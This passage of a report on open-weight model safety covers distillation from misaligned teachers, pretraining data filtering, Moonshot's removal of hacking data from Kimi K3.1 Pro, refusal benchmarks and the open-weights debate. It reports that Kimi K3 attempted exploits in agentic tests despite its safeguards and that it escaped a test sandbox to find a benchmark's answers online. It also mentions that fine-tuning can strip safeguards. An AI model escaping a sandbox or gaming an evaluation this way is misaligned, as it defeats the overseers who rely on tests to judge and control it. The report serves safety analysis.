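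Filtering the text is therefore not enough to make distillation safe, and developers also need to know whether the teacher is aligned. The risk is limited for many of the best-known distilled models, such as Alpaca and DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, because they had different base models from their teachers. The risk is greater when a developer trains specialist versions of a model and distils them back into another copy of it, or when a user downloads a modified Llama or Qwen model and uses it to teach the original.

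### Removing hazardous data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use it. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can remove them. Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, about 400 times as much text as the LIMA dataset contains.

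The models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering protects less when a model has access to a search engine. Developers also have to filter before pretraining begins and can't easily correct a mistake afterwards.

Moonshot AI tried a later and more limited form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although it had not set out to teach this. It traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept general programming tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering evidently did not include the original pretraining.

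Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with an internal test that requires the model to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The released model therefore kept more than four-fifths of the unfiltered version's improvement over Kimi K3.

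The biology and hacking results probably differ for two reasons. First, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the beginning, while Kimi K3 had already learned from unfiltered text. Second, a model can't infer most facts about a pathogen from unrelated text, but exploiting a software flaw relies on reading code, testing ideas and correcting mistakes, which any strong programming model learns. Removing security data may never reduce hacking ability very far unless the developer also accepts a model that is worse at programming.

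### Safety training in the 2026 releases

The largest Western open-weight releases of October 2026 came with safety claims but few details of the training. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had strong safeguards after extra safety post-training and met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework for severe risks. The model card for Meta's smaller August release, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, gives more detail about the method. It lists fine-tuning on selected examples of safe behaviour, including how to respect limits on tools and resist malicious instructions hidden in other text. Reinforcement learning then penalised policy violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. Rewarding helpfulness as well as safety should discourage the kind of overcaution that Bianchi and colleagues found.

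Mistral measured how often open-weight models refuse harmful requests about cyberattacks, using prompts from three public benchmarks. Mistral Large 4 refused 97%, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, the largest Gemma 4 model 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. Mistral also said its model handled legitimate security work without unnecessary refusals, and reported that it scored 51% on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws.

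High refusal rates on such prompts do not guarantee safe behaviour in longer tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, despite its 94% refusal rate in Mistral's comparison. They tested the model as an agent, while two of Mistral's three benchmarks, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, consist of direct harmful requests. Kimi K3 also escaped a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin, and refusal tests don't measure this kind of misbehaviour.

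None of these figures shows how the models behave after someone fine-tunes them. For an open-weight model, it would be more useful to repeat the safety evaluation after training on ordinary data and again after deliberately trying to remove the safeguards.

### The case for and against open weights

Much of the evidence about fragile safety training comes from open-weight models. Xiao and colleagues could examine how much 35 models attended to style words, but they could not do this for GPT-4o mini, whose weights are private. OLMo's developers had published its instruction data, so Xiao and colleagues could also check whether those words were common in it. Askin and colleagues needed to train both the teacher model and the student model. Outsiders can run such experiments on a proprietary model only as far as its developer allows.

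Open weights also help people defend their own systems. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that more organisations can use open-weight models to inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. They can do this without sending private code to another company.

The argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer has less control after release. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, block accounts, add filters around the model and replace a faulty version. It loses most of these options when it publishes the weights, because people can run old copies indefinitely and remove any safeguards added in training. Safeguards can also be removed from proprietary models, as the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, but OpenAI could still change or close the service those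 experiments used. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

The harm a release adds depends on what people can already get. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash also scored higher on Moonshot's test, at 85.7%, so attackers already had a stronger alternative by that measure.

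This standard limits the extra risk from any one release but not the overall danger, because it permits more capable open-weight models as the best proprietary models improve. An equally capable proprietary model also poses less risk if its developer can monitor users and refuse service. Test scores don't measure that difference, so a developer would need to compare what attackers can do with each model in practice, including after they have fine-tuned the open one.
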